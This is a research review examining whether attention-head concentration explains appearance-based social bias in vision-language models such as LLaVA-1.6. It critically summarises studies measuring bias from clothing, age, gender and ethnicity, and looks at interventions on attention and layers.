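There is good evidence that people's appearance changes the answers of vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.6, but much weaker evidence about why. Raj and colleagues suggested that LLaVA-1.6 may rely on appearance because so few of its heads carry information from the image. Even if these dominant heads favour faces and clothing, the model's judgements about people could have another cause.

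### How much looks change the answers

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully controlled measurements. The researchers generated 500 portraits of imaginary people and edited one feature at a time, such as glasses, beard or clothes. Because the person stays the same, a change in the model's answer should come from the edit. They kept 34 kinds of edit and tested 15,726 images.

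Six open models chose between two descriptions of each person, such as "wealthy" or "poor". There were 25 such pairs, and each model answered every question 12 times, with the options in different orders. The preference score $\phi_i$ is the fraction of valid answers that pick the favourable description in pair *i*. The effect of an edit is

$$\Delta_i = \phi_i(\text{edited}) - \phi_i(\text{original})$$

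If a model picks "wealthy" 6 times out of 12 for the original portrait and 9 times for the edited one, the effect is 0.25.

Clothes had the largest effects. For thin people, worn-out clothing lowered the preference score by 0.182 and business dress raised it by 0.094, averaged over all six models and all 25 pairs. Features of the face had much smaller effects. Facial hair, make-up and glasses each raised the score by about 0.04.

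The pictures with new clothes show the whole body, while the originals show only the head and shoulders, so each number for clothing reflects both the clothes and the wider view. Comparing two outfits avoids this problem because both pictures show the whole body. The gap between worn-out clothing and business dress was 0.276 for thin people and 0.304 for obese people, a large effect for a change of outfit.

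Kolli and colleagues compared eight styles of dress across age groups. All eight helped elderly people more than young people, by 0.065 to 0.091, and the researchers concluded that age amplifies the effect of fashion. But this difference was similar for evening wear and sports clothes, so it could come partly from the full-body view, where the face is smaller and its age is harder to see.

About 15 of the 34 edits account for nearly 80% of the total shift in judgements. If all 34 had equal effects, it would take 28 to reach 80%. The effects are uneven, but they are not concentrated in a very small group of edits.

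Kolli and colleagues also compared groups of people in the unedited portraits. For each pair of descriptions, they calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average preference scores, then averaged the results over all 25 pairs. For example, three body types with average scores of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 have a spread of 0.12. The last column of the table shows how often an edit moved the preference score by at least 0.25.

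| Model | Age | Body type | Ethnicity | Gender | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 17% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 30% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 13% |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 15% |

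LLaVA-1.6 has the largest spread by body type and almost the largest by age. Its differences by ethnicity and gender are about a third as large. This version of LLaVA-1.6 uses Mistral as its language model instead of Vicuna, so its individual heads don't correspond to those in the Vicuna version.

*StylisticBias* prompted the models to judge "based only on visible appearance" and used pictures with plain white backgrounds. It therefore shows that looks affect the answers, but not that the models ignore better evidence, because the pictures contained none.

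### What VIGNETTE found in LLaVA-1.6

The pictures in *VIGNETTE* have a setting, and LLaVA-1.6 was good at reading it. In all eight identity groups, it answered factual questions about who was doing what more accurately than the other two models Raj and colleagues tested. It still did poorly on the stereotyping questions in every group. The factual questions were fairly easy because the wrong activities were chosen at random, but the results show that LLaVA-1.6 can use information about the activity as well as the person.

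The results for particular identities are harder to apply to LLaVA-1.6 because Raj and colleagues mostly pool the three models' results. In the pooled decision-making results, the models often chose people labelled "handsome" or "attractive" and chose those labelled "fat", "disfigured" or "ugly" less often. This looks like an appearance heuristic, but an inconsistent one, since the open models often chose "fat" people in a smaller test with 100 images of cooking.

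Selection frequencies averaged over a whole group of identities are a poor measure of bias. When a model must choose one of two people, their selection frequencies add up to 100%, so the average will be close to 50% whether the model chooses at random or always prefers the same kind of person.

Raj and colleagues report one result for LLaVA-1.6 alone on real photographs. They paired photographs of people of different ethnicities who were cooking or programming, and the model strongly preferred those labelled Hispanic. For cooking, this was one of the cases where results from real and generated images differed most.

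The test that replaced identity labels with "the left person" and "the right person" helps separate the effects of words and pictures. Where the selection frequency stayed about the same, the preference probably came from the picture, since the options no longer described anyone. Where it changed greatly or reversed, Raj and colleagues suggest that the labels had influenced the original choices, or that the models had confused left and right. They don't say which model the comparison covers, so we can't tell from it how much LLaVA-1.6 depends on the labels.

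Bias on one kind of question also did not predict bias on another. The models stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people unfavourably but often selected them for roles. They judged college students capable but seldom selected them. A general preference for certain looks would not easily produce these reversals, so any explanation based on attention heads also has to account for how the bias changes with the question.

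### Which layers respond to a gender word

Zhao and colleagues also applied their gender-swap test, which changes only the gender word in the question, to the layers of the language model. Their main tests used 500 photographs per model from each of two datasets, MS-COCO and FACET. FACET labels people by occupation and gender.

During the run with the swapped gender word, they mixed activity from the run with the true gender into one layer at a time:

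$$A = 0.4\,A_{\text{true}} + 0.6\,A_{\text{swapped}}$$

Let $y_0$ be the model's score for "yes" with the true gender, $y_1$ its score with the swapped gender, and $y_l$ its score after the mixing in layer *l*. The layer's share of the effect is

$$R_l = \frac{y_1 - y_l}{y_1 - y_0}$$

The share is 0% if the mixing changes nothing, 100% if it restores the original score, and more than 100% if it overshoots that score. The table shows the shares for three language layers, numbered from zero, and for the layers of the image encoder.

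| Model | Photographs | Layer 0 | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FACET | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MS-COCO | 24% | 27% | 28% | 23–24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | FACET | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | MS-COCO | 67% | 84% | 87% | 63–64% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MS-COCO | 49% | 59% | 60% | 48% |

In LLaVA-1.5, later language layers have larger shares. In a more detailed test of the 7B model on 100 FACET photographs, almost all of the growth occurs between layers 4 and 10, and the share then stays between about 61% and 65%. On MS-COCO, the 7B model's share hardly grows.

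Zhao and colleagues conclude that the encoder has a larger role in LLaVA-1.6-7B than in LLaVA-1.5, but their figure of about 30% for LLaVA-1.5 applies only to the 7B version. In the 13B version, the encoder's share is 63% to 79%, higher than the 44% to 48% in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

The encoder shares should all be zero, since the photograph did not change. In every row of the table, the first language layer's share is within about four percentage points of the encoder's, which suggests that the calculation adds a roughly constant amount to every layer. If so, the later language layers add about 31 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, 4 points on MS-COCO, and 12 points in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

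A more basic problem with calling the effect bias is that swapping the gender word also changes the correct answer. If the photograph shows a female nurse, the correct answer is "yes" to a question about a female nurse and "no" to one about a male nurse. A model that always recognised gender correctly and had no stereotypes would show the largest effect. The test therefore partly measures how the model checks a word against the picture.

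A follow-up experiment provides little evidence that the layer shares show where bias arises. Zhao and colleagues weakened the feed-forward network in each of six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured the change in their bias score. Those changes had a correlation of only 0.33 with the layers' effects. Layer 16 had the second-largest effect of the six, but weakening it barely changed the score. Six layers are too few for a reliable correlation. Weakening the encoder changed the score more, but that may be only because the model could no longer recognise what was in the picture.

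None of these results concern individual heads. A layer's share of the effect could be the same whether the effect passed through one of its heads, all of them or its feed-forward network.

### What happens when some attention is blocked

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, blocks attention between whole classes of token. They gave a LLaVA model 5,000 gender-balanced FACET photographs and compared five attention patterns with the ordinary model. In the pattern they recommend, text tokens receive information from image tokens, which is meant to make the answer depend less on associations learned from text.

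| Attention pattern | Reported score | Answers that name a gender | Share of those that name a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.9274 | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Text attends to image | 0.9908 | 4,791 | 48.1% |
| Text and image attend to each other | 0.9938 | 4,518 | 46.9% |
| Image attends to image | 0.9995 | 466 | 44.6% |
| Text attends to text | 0.9988 | 244 | 63.1% |
| Image attends to text | 0.9994 | 9 | 55.6% |

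The researchers treat a score of 1 as best and conclude that text attending to the image reduces bias while preserving nearly all the answers. But their printed formula gives 1 to an answer with the wrong gender and 0 to one with the right gender. They also say answers without a gender don't count, yet nine answers each scored 0 or 1 can't average 0.9994. Until they clarify the calculation, the rise from 0.9274 to 0.9908 can't be taken as a reduction in bias.

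The counts are easier to interpret, and they were most balanced for the ordinary model. That model could still have relied on stereotypes, because errors such as calling female guards men and male nurses women can cancel out in the totals. When text could attend only to text, 63% of the answers that named a gender named a man. This is consistent with the language model adding its own bias, but fewer than 5% of answers in that condition named any gender.

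*ViD* uses a different score for gender bias on FACET and reports that it fell by 14.7%, from 0.114 to 0.097. Even if that reduction is real, the intervention changes attention between classes of token without targeting individual heads, so it can't show whether a few dominant heads produced the bias.

### The best case for the explanation

The proposed explanation depends on each head giving a text token only one vector, a weighted average of the transformed values of the tokens it attends to. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its image attention on a cook's face and 0.1 on the pan, and their transformed values are equally large. The face then contributes nine times as much as the pan. Other heads can supply more information about the pan if many are active, but if only a few are active and all of them favour faces, later layers may receive too little information about the cooking to use it, and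 the model would have to rely mainly on the person's looks.

The best evidence for this comes from Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 models questions such as "Is the main figure in this picture a nurse?" about photographs from FACET, then used activations and gradients to estimate how much each image token contributed to the answer. Regions such as the face and skin tended to contribute more for groups whose occupations the models recognised less accurately. In their example, the face and skin mattered more for male nurses, and clothing, posture and background more for female nurses.

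To measure this, Ji and colleagues kept only the image tokens that contributed most to the occupation answer and asked the model about the person's gender. If it could still answer, those tokens contained information about gender, which lowered the fairness score. For each of the four models, they examined the 12 occupations with the largest accuracy gaps between men and women. In all 48 cases, the gender with higher accuracy also had the higher fairness score. For machinists in LLaVA-1.6-7B, the accuracy gap was 40 percentage points and the gap in fairness scores was 0.40.

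This pattern doesn't show that attention to faces caused the errors. For example, men photographed as nurses may wear less recognisable uniforms than women do. The model would then have less evidence from clothing, which could make its answers less accurate and also give the face more weight. Ji and colleagues also measured contributions by image token, not by head, so the same pattern could arise whether a few heads or hundreds carried the information.

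There is some evidence that a few heads can contribute to social bias in other models. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) found that four of the 384 heads in a version of CLIP encoded gender when the task was to recognise occupations. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages lowered a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. For text-only language models, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, who found that a small subset of heads contributed disproportionately to biased associations.

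Neither result involves the heads that carry image information to the words of an answer, and the drop in CLIP is only 5%. Yasser and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects for age than for gender, and suggest that more of the network encodes age bias. In *StylisticBias*, LLaVA-1.6 had a much larger spread by age than by gender. Gender bias was the easiest to trace to individual heads in CLIP, but it is one of the weaker kinds in LLaVA-1.6. The two studies use different tasks and models, so this difference is only a reason for caution.

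### Why a few heads need not lose the scene

A few heads can still attend to many parts of a picture, because each head calculates new attention weights for every text token. For a 20-token question, three heads can produce up to 60 different sets of attention weights over the image. The gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B moved from panel to panel as the model described a comic strip, and the localization heads in LLaVA-1.5 followed the phrases in the text. Such heads could supply information about the cook, the pan and the stove at different points in the question. For head concentration to explain judging people by appearance, the dominant heads would have to keep attending to people even when the text is about something else, which Raj and colleagues did not test.

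A head that attends to a face may also copy information about the rest of the image, because the patches have already exchanged information in the image encoder, as Luo and colleagues explain. It is an open question how much information a patch of skin contains about the scene, but LLaVA-1.5 could answer questions about simple scenes with only a few encoder sink tokens as input. A head that attends to one or two tokens can therefore, in principle, carry a summary of the whole image.

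The factual results in *VIGNETTE* also suggest that information about the scene reaches the answer. If the dominant heads had lost information about what people were doing, LLaVA-1.6 should have struggled to identify their activities. The model could still lose finer details, such as how well someone was cooking, since the factual questions did not test for them.

Both people in a decision-making image are doing the same thing, so a choice based on appearance is also poor evidence that the model failed to process the activity.

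### How bias can arise without a narrow route

A model can read the image correctly and still apply a stereotype afterwards. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports tests of 22 open models, including several from the LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 families. The LLaVA-1.6 models recognised occupations with 89% accuracy in one set of photographs and gender with 96% accuracy in another. The second set excluded photographs that gave clues about a person's job. The researchers also used it to ask the models whether people had traits such as arrogance, which a picture can't establish.

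In every model, answers differed significantly between men and women for more than 65% of the personality traits. The models tended to associate negative traits with men. They could have answered "unsure", but the LLaVA-1.6 models did so for only about 30% of the prompts and the LLaVA-1.5 models for 9%. The models had the correct information about gender, so a failure to recognise the person can't explain these differences. The bias came from what the models associated with gender.

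The results of *StylisticBias* also point to associations between looks and words. Averaged over the edits, the largest shift towards the favourable description was 0.244 for "stylish" and 0.114 for "wealthy". It was close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". The network had the same heads for all these questions, so concentration in a few heads can't be the whole explanation. However, different words can activate different heads, and Kolli and colleagues didn't measure attention.

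Words in the question can also trigger bias without a picture. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares how several models respond to prompts about social relationships when given the full image, a blank image or no image. Gender bias appeared in all three conditions, and removing the image usually didn't change its direction. In *VIGNETTE*, the answer options often include labels such as "tattooed man", so some of the bias may come from the wording. An attention map would still show attention to the image even if the image had little effect on the model's choice.

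Images often increase a model's bias. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) reports that GPT-4o showed negligible bias when it received text descriptions and much more when it received images, especially for race, health and socioeconomic status. In a story-writing task, *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a gender bias score of 21.43 for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B and 27.32 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images. These are different models, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

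Raj and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 with and without images. The model chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often with text alone. Both text and images therefore affect the model's choices, but their relative influence may differ in LLaVA-1.6.

The answer can also be biased when attention is spread evenly across heads and across the picture. Suppose all 32 heads in a layer attend equally to a man and a woman who are cooking, and together pass on accurate information about both. A later feed-forward network could still add 1 to the logit for the man because it associates men with the word "chef". If the two logits were otherwise equal, the model would choose the man with 73% probability.

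The chef example in *VIGNETTE* fits this possibility, since Raj and colleagues interpret it as bias even though the mean attention values were evenly scattered. If they are right, the model could produce bias without concentrating its average attention on one part of the picture.
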